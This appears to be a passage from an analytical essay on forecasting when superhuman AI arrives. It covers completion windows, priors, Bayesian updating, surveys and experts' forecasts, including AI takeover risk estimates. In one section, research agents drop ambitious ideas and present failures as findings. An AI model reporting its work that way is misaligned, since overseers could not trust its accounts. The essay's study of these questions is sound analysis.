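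Wang and Yudkowsky both make a claim about the completion window, the time between a proof of concept and the reliable, general form of a capability. The likely length of that window depends on what someone has demonstrated, and people use "proof of concept" for three very different things.

### An existence proof, a first success, a prototype

An existence proof shows that something is possible, but not when it will be achieved. The human brain shows that a physical object running on about 20 watts can be generally intelligent. Birds had always shown that things heavier than air can fly, but the Wright brothers didn't fly their airplane until 1903. The brain is also an existence proof for human-level AI only. Nobody has observed a mind much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, though a human-level system that ran faster and in millions of copies might be a route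 to one.

A proof of concept is a single success, however costly or unreliable. For example, in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. We can estimate how long such a success will take to become useful if we know how much cheaper it has to get and how fast its cost is falling. This again means dividing distance by rate, with distance measured in cost. Something that first works at a cost of a million dollars, but would be useful at a thousand, will take three years to become useful if its cost falls tenfold a year.

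Paying for more attempts can sometimes make up for an AI's unreliability. Suppose an AI solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty. About 150 attempts then give a 95% chance of at least one success, and if a computer can recognise the correct answer, the user never has to look at the failures. But if nobody can easily tell good answers from bad ones, extra attempts only add more answers to check, and the system itself has to become more reliable.

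A working prototype does the whole job under realistic conditions but is still too expensive or clumsy for general use. Its builders can list its faults and schedule repairs, so the remaining time is often short. The United States tested its plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped one of the same design on Nagasaki 24 days later.

### The premises

Written out, the argument for a short window is:

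1. Someone has shown the capability.
2. What remains is engineering on a known path.
3. Such work usually finishes within a few years at the current level of effort.
4. So the full capability is near.

The argument that a proof of concept means completion is near often fails at its first step, because the demonstration covered something narrower than the full task. In October 2005, five robot vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, on a course closed to ordinary traffic. The race showed that a computer could follow a rough track, but developing the other abilities that driving requires took most of the next two decades.

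It can also be hard to judge whether the path is known. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The system's developers thought machine translation might be solved within three to five years, since it seemed to need only more words and rules. But rules of that sort never worked well on ordinary text, and good general translation came some sixty years later from a different method, neural networks. So a first success is weak evidence about timing unless the method behind it can be extended to the full problem.

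An unexpected difficulty doesn't always mean a long delay. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos discovered that their simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium. They switched to a much harder design and tested it about a year later.

They could do so because they had enormous resources, with the Manhattan Project employing about 130,000 people at its peak. By contrast, the American government cut most of its funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, which must have lengthened that window. An estimate made "at the current level of effort" therefore assumes that this level will continue. For AI, that assumption currently favours a short window, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but it would fail if governments or the companies deliberately slowed down.

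### How long completion has taken

Past cases help check the claim that such work usually takes a few years. Each row starts from the first success rather than the discovery that success was possible.

| Case | First success | Reliable or general form | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | Score of 3% | Score of 84.6% | 9 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
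| CORE-Bench, reproducing papers | About 20%, 2024 | Saturated | 15 months |
| Go | AI beats a professional, October 2015 | AI beats the top-ranked player, May 2017 | 19 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | Under 10%, January 2025 | Unfinished | Over 22 months |
| Atomic bomb | Chain reaction, December 1942 | Test, July 1945 | 2.6 years |
| Penicillin | First patient, February 1941 | Mass supply, June 1944 | 3.3 years |
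| Transistor | December 1947 | Transistor radio on sale, late 1954 | 6.9 years |
| Gene therapy for inherited disease | First trial, September 1990 | First US approval, December 2017 | 27 years |
| Machine translation | January 1954 | Neural systems, about 2016 | About 62 years |
| Driverless cars | DARPA race, October 2005 | Unfinished: robotaxis in some cities | Over 21 years |
| Fusion power | Hydrogen bomb, November 1952 | Unfinished | 74 years |

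Humanity's Last Exam hasn't reached its second anniversary, so it can't yet count for or against any of the periods below. These are the shares of the other eleven that finished in time:

| Finished within | All eleven | Four tests and games | Seven technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 (36%) | 4 | 0 |
| 5 years | 6 (55%) | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years | 7 (64%) | 4 | 3 |

All four tests and games in the combined figures finished within two years, but only three of the seven technologies had finished after ten. An AI company can run a test thousands of times and train on the results, whereas gene therapy developers had to wait to see what happened to patients.

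Timing progress from a benchmark's release also leaves out earlier work, because people aim new benchmarks just beyond what current systems can do. FrontierMath's 14 months exclude the years of work on language models before it existed. The end point is debatable too. A system that scores 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the average person's 60% or so, still fails some puzzles. Epoch AI also corrected FrontierMath along the way, so the 97.6% is for 43 problems, not the original 50.

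Errors in a test's answer key can also keep AI from reaching a full score. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If a fifth of all the exam's official answers were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score around 80%, and an AI that did the same would seem to be stuck short of the goal.

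The choice of starting point matters more for the technologies. The bomb's window is 6.6 years if counted from the discovery of fission in December 1938, and penicillin's is nearly 16 if counted from Alexander Fleming's observation in 1928. Those two changes reduce the share of all cases finished within five years from 55% to 36%. Driverless cars could start in 1995, when a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a drive across America. Someone who wants a short window can nearly always find a late enough success to start from. Fusion could start as late as December 2022, when an American laboratory first got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. That result proved the principle but was a long way from a power station, because the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy in electricity as the pellet released.

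### Remembered successes

Even if the eleven cases were a random sample, 6 out of 11 would be compatible with a true five-year share between about 23% and 83%. But they aren't random, because someone listing inventions from memory thinks of famous ones, and most of those are famous because somebody finished them.

The size of the bias is easy to work out under a simple assumption. Suppose that a demonstration completed within the period is k times as likely to get onto the list as one that wasn't. If a of the n listed cases finished in time, the true share is

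a / (a + k × (n − a))

| How much likelier a finished case is to be listed (k) | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely (1) | 36% | 55% | 64% |
| 3 times | 16% | 29% | 37% |
| 10 times | 5% | 11% | 15% |

A threefold bias is enough to turn "usually within five years" into "usually not".

Nobody knows k. Fusion and driverless cars are on the list because they are famous for being slow, which biases the list in the other direction, toward slow projects. Abandoned projects are the most likely to be missing. In 1956 American engineers ran a jet engine on heat from a nuclear reactor, and five years later the government cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft it was meant for. Few people now would mention that test if asked for examples of a proof of concept. A fairer study would take everything that a science magazine reported as a first success in,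 say, 1990, and follow each item to the present.

The historical record gives some support to a short window for tests with checkable answers, but rather little for whole technologies. Forecasters could use it to set a starting probability, then adjust for whatever is unusual about AI. It is more useful to ask whether today's demonstrations are more like those tests or more like early versions of whole technologies.

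### Agents that do research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct bad behaviour in other models. They chose ten problems that benchmarks already measure, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried and start again.

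The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one problem, covering seven of the ten. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

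The comparison favours the agents. They could revise their methods after each score, while the researchers submitted one idea and never saw a result. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either failed to help or harmed the model's other abilities, so the agents didn't have much to beat. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores contained random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

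Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. For problems that a benchmark can measure, this is close to a working prototype, and I expect it to become routine soon.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work.

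The two agents did all the engineering, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete manuscripts. But the authors rejected both manuscripts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When quick tests on small datasets failed, the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas and wrote up the failures as findings. They asked AI reviewers for criticism and got plenty, but responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

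The main agents in both studies ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results can't come from the model's general ability. Chen's agents got a score after every attempt, and in some runs they switched to another training method once it scored better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly. They mostly got this wrong, which suggests that success at improving a score is not a proof of concept for open-ended research.

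Kirgis and colleagues mention two possible first successes at open-ended research: a paper by an AI system that passed review for a conference workshop in 2025, and another that a company says got into the main proceedings of a leading language-research conference. They don't put much weight on either, because papers are easy to produce and reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one in, so a claimed success is weak evidence unless the number of attempts is known.

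The rejections are also limited as evidence. The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had their own answers to the same questions. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result, but companies have released stronger models since. Twelve of the collaborators made predictions before the experiment, and their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. But although these forecasters were well informed, nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

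It also matters how much of AI progress needs open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If companies can make most of the progress they need by improving well-defined scores, Chen's result is more relevant, and agents that would never get a paper into NeurIPS could still speed up progress a great deal. The rejections are more relevant if progress eventually depends on new questions and approaches.

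### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has in effect published its own estimate of a completion window. The Information reported that in October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached the first goal, which leaves 18 months for the second.

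Meeting a public deadline gives OpenAI some credibility about its own progress, but OpenAI also wrote the definition and took the measurements. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still fail often. A month later, OpenAI's agents still failed at most tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so OpenAI had shown that its agents could do such research, but not yet that they could do it reliably.

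The company also reported that its agents do 3.1 workdays' worth of work for each workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still decide what needs doing and divide the work into pieces.

The step from intern to researcher therefore includes learning to choose problems, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' work failed to do. The 18 months would be plausible if the step only required handling longer tasks and making fewer errors. OpenAI says it is making strong progress, but it hasn't shown even a first success at choosing problems. Its planned researcher would also still work under human supervision, so even its arrival on schedule in March 2028 would not by itself mean that a Superhuman AI Researcher existed, let alone strongly superhuman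 AI.

### Mathematics in 2026

The most dramatic demonstrations are in mathematics. According to Understanding AI, on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced the first solution by a language model to a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, which Understanding AI counts as 706 significant results.

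Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so those results are less original than they first appeared. OpenAI supplied computer-checkable proofs for many of the October manuscripts and warned that the others might contain errors.

The Riemann Hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Claude made progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis (Howlett, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*). In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version and that human experts had worked through the argument. The full proof followed a month later.

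Mathematicians have checked the proof unusually thoroughly since Common Dreams called the claim unverified. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the hypothesis that experts had earlier written down in Lean's mathematical library, and several separate programs checked the reasoning. Within a week, Anthropic staff had used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. A mathematician at the University of Waterloo ran the shorter version through checkers and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

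No person yet understands the whole proof. As of December 2026 no journal has published a complete human-readable account, and the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether its rules allow it to pay the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These are open questions about credit and explanation, and the proof itself is very unlikely to be wrong.

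It is less clear what the proof demonstrates about AI. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computation he used. He had prepared for this problem for years and directed Claude toward a promising approach, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. So this is a first success for an outstanding specialist working with AI, and nobody can calculate when such proofs will be cheap without knowing how much computation this one took.

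On the same day, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had a rival proof, a 900-page draft written without AI. Mathematicians are still examining it. If it is correct, an unaided human could also have solved the problem in 2026, and Claude's success would be weaker evidence of abilities beyond the human range.

The time between AI's first successes in mathematics and broadly superhuman performance now looks short. A computer can check each result, which was also the main advantage of the historical cases that finished quickly. It is harder to check whether a theorem is worth proving, but even without the skill to judge this, AI could soon prove most of what mathematicians ask it to.

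This doesn't mean that strongly superhuman AI is equally near. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI would be vastly superhuman at mathematics and other formal subjects but worse than people at most white-collar jobs. He has since written that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace in mathematics. His forecast for formal subjects is coming true at the early end of his range, and METR's finding that models design useless evaluations fits his forecast for white-collar jobs.

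The main way Hilton's forecast could fail is if AI speeds up AI research, a possibility he set aside. Understanding AI suggests that proving a theorem resembles some of the mathematical work that makes models more capable. If so, superhuman AI mathematicians might soon find much better training algorithms. But those gains would have to carry over to work without checkable answers, so the Riemann proof is weaker evidence for early superintelligence than people might infer from its fame.

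### When there is nothing to see

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky made the reverse argument, that a lack of visible progress doesn't show that a goal is distant. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was about 90% likely to be impossible, three years before he produced one. If the people closest to an invention could be so wrong, others were unlikely to predict it.

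The title refers to an experiment from the 1960s, in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. 75% of students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, and less by telling people about a fire. He expected no such signal for AGI, only signs that were each open to dispute.

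The reaction to the Riemann proof matches that expectation well. He called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", a warning sign that people had named in advance. Some people took the proof as evidence of imminent superintelligence, while others took it as the work of a very good mathematics program. Experts had expected a long wait. Only a month earlier, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested that humans and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050. Professional-level forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year.

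Yudkowsky's historical examples, like a list of famous inventions, are a biased sample. People retell the stories about Wright and Fermi because both men were so wrong, and they rarely retell stories about scientists who correctly said that a goal was fifty years away. The examples prove that a goal can be near without looking near, but they don't show how often that happens.

The two arguments also limit each other. Someone who expects AI sooner after each impressive demonstration must expect it later when none appears. Otherwise every possible observation would move the forecast in the same direction, so the forecaster could have moved it before looking. The adjustments needn't be equal. If a first success would often come just before the finished capability, its absence is only weak evidence that the capability is far off, and Yudkowsky is right to make little of it. If first successes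 normally come years ahead, as with gene therapy, their absence is stronger evidence of a long wait, and their appearance is weaker evidence of a short one.

As of August 2026, Claude had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and agents had failed to write an acceptable paper. The failure in mathematics lasted another three months. The failure in open-ended research might be just as brief, although that field has nothing like Lean for checking whether an agent has succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models. If the original authors accepted several of the results, that would be a real proof of concept for open-ended research, and the argument for a short window would then be based on the right capability.

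## Turning evidence into a probability

Someone who finds the Riemann proof impressive still has to decide whether it raises the chance of strongly superhuman AI by 2030 from 20% to 25% or from 20% to 60%. That depends on how much more likely such a proof is if strongly superhuman AI is close than if it is far away. The starting figure of 20% needs a justification too. One way to get a starting figure is to consider only how long people have been trying to build AI.

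### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely before the first trial. If something has not happened in any of n trials, his rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next one.

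Researchers usually date the start of AI as a field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy years without human-level AI then give it a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, of arriving in the next year. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

which leaves about 12% for arrival within ten years.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that the rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. The rule leaves out the common knowledge that very ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year, so only the failures since then lower its estimate. After seventy years the choice between months and years hardly matters, but the overly high starting probability still inflates the 12%.

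### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failed years, the hazard rate (the probability of success in the next year, given none so far) is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success within m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's full method has another input, which sets how much failures lower the probability. With his usual setting, 100 failures lower an initial probability of 1/100 to 1/200. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example of a setting where the same failures lower it only to 1/110.

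To choose N, Davidson looked at how long comparable projects had taken. He listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had deliberately set out to develop, and their median completion time was 75 years. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak. With 70 failed years, the formula gives:

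| First-trial probability | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AI reduce Davidson's central hazard rate only from 1/300 to 1/370 per year. A much lower estimate must therefore come mainly from believing, before counting those years, that AI would take many centuries.

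Davidson also defined a trial in two other ways, as a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers had ever done and as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. In 2021 his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted trials in years, 8% when he used research work and 15% when he used computation. Research and computation were growing quickly, so under those two definitions the coming years contained far more trials than most earlier ones. If the computation used for the largest training run grows 3.75-fold in a year, that year counts as 133 trials, but if it grows by 10%, the year counts as ten. Davidson gave each of the three definitions a 30% weight, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reached an overall probability of 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

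A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless, because nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. That is a fair complaint about the exact number, but someone who refuses to choose one still needs a starting estimate. More seriously, the method ignores how close AI is to AGI, as Davidson acknowledged. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term probabilities too high because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but in 2026 it probably makes them too low.

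### How far one report moves the odds

Bayes' rule combines a starting probability with new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where 20% is 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose that in October 2026 a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027. The forecaster then reads METR's November report on Anthropic, and thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if SAR was that close and a 15% chance if it was further off, since a temporary boost or a benchmark that overstated progress could also have produced it. The report was four times as likely to appear if SAR was that close, so the forecaster multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 4, giving even odds, or 50%.

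A sceptic who thinks that benchmarks often exaggerate might raise the 15% to 30%, which makes the ratio 2 and the result 33%. Someone who had already concluded from the companies' own statements that progress was speeding up should move even less. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, describes his updates after the report as minor because he had already made the major ones. He and the AI Futures Project could therefore read the same report, reason equally well and change their forecasts by very different amounts.

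A surprising result doesn't by itself change a forecast date. The AI Futures Project's August model had put the chance of such an acceleration below 4%. If that chance had been the same whether SAR was near or far, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the forecast would not have changed. But a result that a model gave a low probability is evidence against that model if a rival model gave it a high probability.

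By the same rule, raising Davidson's 1/370 to a one-in-three chance of arrival within a year requires evidence that is about 185 times likelier if AI is about to arrive than if it isn't. Four independent pieces of evidence as strong as the METR report in the example would be enough, since their combined ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. But the evidence of late 2026 comes largely from one company, so four reports may be only slightly stronger evidence than two. Davidson's figure is also for AGI, so the same forecast for strongly superhuman AI would need more evidence.

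### Models that disagree

A forecaster with several models can weight each one and average their probabilities. Averaging their dates makes less sense, because if one model predicts arrival around 2028 and another around 2048, neither gives any reason to expect 2038.

The weights should be updated by the same rule as evidence comes in. Suppose a forecaster in August gave the AI Futures model a weight of 80% and a rival model 20%, and that under the rival model an acceleration as large as the one METR's figures imply had a 30% chance. Taking the chance under the AI Futures model as 4%, multiplying each weight by the matching chance gives 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The AI Futures model's weight therefore falls to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.06), or about 35%. Filtering one model's simulations, as Lifland and colleagues did, is reasonable if one of the simulations is roughly right, but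 it gives no weight to the possibility that none is.

A forecaster should therefore assign some probability to all of their models being wrong. Suppose the models together give an 80% chance that strongly superhuman AI arrives by 2030 and a 1% chance that it arrives after 2060 or never. Suppose also that the forecaster would put those chances at 15% and 50% if the models are wrong.

| Weight on "all my models are wrong" | Arrival by 2030 | After 2060, or never |
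|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1% |
| 5% | 77% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 11% |

The middle of the forecast changes modestly, but the late tail becomes eleven times as large, and in the last row more than 90% of that tail comes from the catch-all. The same happens to the early tail. If the chance of arrival within three months is only 0.1% under the models, even a small weight on an unforeseen breakthrough will account for most of the total probability of arrival that soon.

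The best guide to the size of this weight is how often similar models have failed, since a model itself provides no basis for setting it. The AI Futures Project's forecast moved by five years in 2025, mostly because the project corrected its assumptions, so a weight near zero is hard to defend.

### Surveys, panels and Metaculus

Other forecasters survey many people instead of building a model. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% answered in December 2024, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

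The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). Metaculus, a public forecasting site, lets anyone enter a prediction and combines the results.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
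| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Its superforecasters, same period | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| The same site | First general AI system | October 2032 |

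The first two rows look inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 56 years later. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. People may picture laboratory machines when they read about tasks, and mass redundancies when they read about occupations. Eight years of progress brought the date for tasks forward by 19 years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042, and the change of wording moves the answer about three times as far.

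The dates in the institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, need a different correction because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. Someone who held that view and accepted the median date of 2050 would give AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their even-odds date would be later.

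None of these questions is about strongly superhuman AI, but AI Impacts asked about it in 2022. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of becoming better than humans at every task. Forecasters who assume a fast feedback loop expect that transition to take about a year.

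Expert opinion hasn't moved steadily in one direction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. AI Impacts' respondents said 2061 in 2016, but those in December 2024 gave a date within the 2040–2050 range. The surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so some of this movement may not reflect a change of opinion.

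The respondents may also be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports a bias in AI Impacts' sampling that may work the other way. Leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew from, so their researchers, who see unreleased models, are probably under-represented. Medians also hide wide disagreement. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

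Every answer in the table is out of date. AI Impacts' respondents answered when reasoning models were only a few months old, nearly two years before METR's report on Anthropic. Even the Metaculus readings came before that report and the Riemann proof. A crude correction is to assume that the answers keep shifting at the same rate. AI Impacts' date moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so two more years at that rate would put it in the early 2030s. But this extrapolates from only the latest change. The previous change was 12 years, and before that the date had hardly moved.

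### What individuals said in late 2026

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking for himself, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Eleven days later, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared forecasts with Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Patel gave his own date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

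| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year | No slowing |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion, with AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown |
| Erdil | The same | 10–20% within three years | None stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | None stated |
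| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | None stated |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" | None stated |

Hinton's 10% figure, from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), combines the chance that superintelligence arrives within the decade with the chance that it then kills everyone, so it doesn't give an arrival date. It would imply a 50% chance of arrival within the decade if he thought superintelligence had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, but only a 20% chance of arrival if he thought it had a one-in-two chance. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

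Christiano's warnings about AI takeover also concern a later and less certain event than arrival. He told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year is closer to 10% than 1%. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "high risk" within three years. In the lectures summarised in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance at about 50% if companies build AI as fast as they can. That last figure is not an arrival forecast, because it is the chance of a takeover and assumes that companies build at full speed.

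The best-known sceptics of short forecasts mostly decline to give a date, while people who expect AI soon are more willing to name a year. A collection of published dates therefore skews earlier than opinion as a whole. Neither the workplace data that Naam relies on nor Tadepalli's doubts about 2027 rule out 2032. Mother Jones reports that even among AI safety researchers, few fear disaster within months, and most think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. These researchers belong to a small community (Christiano and Ajeya Cotra are married), so their forecasts aren't independent.

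### Definition and disagreement

Part of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. Christiano could give a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and still share Patel's date of 2030. The same Metaculus users give dates four years apart on the two questions because the second involves harder tests.

Kokotajlo and Erdil were forecasting the same event over nearly the same period, so they do disagree, but by less than their medians suggest. Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and one piece of evidence as strong as the METR report in the worked example would raise it to 50%. His median of 2040 is much later because he thinks that, without an explosion, progress will depend on slower growth in computers and data. Two people who agree about what would happen with and without an explosion can have medians more than ten years apart if one gives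 the explosion a 55% chance and the other gives it 45%.

The remaining dispute is whether AI can improve itself many times over with a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely. Patel describes a study he paid for, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and it came mostly from improved filtering and AI-generated text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers perhaps could too. The study supports Patel's side, but it covers only the first stage of training. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat.

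Definitions explain less of the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures authors. The institute's definition of AGI is close to that of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and probably a little easier to meet, yet the panel's date is 2050 while the AI Futures authors give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Some of the difference is because the panel answered before the acceleration METR reported. The rest seems to be disagreement about whether automated research would quickly lead to competence at everything else.

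### If nobody slows down

Christiano and the AI Futures authors forecast what will happen if companies and governments don't deliberately slow AI down. To get the probability of what will actually happen, one has to include the other case:

P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival, given a slowdown)

Suppose Christiano's one in three assumes no slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce it to 5%. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 25%.

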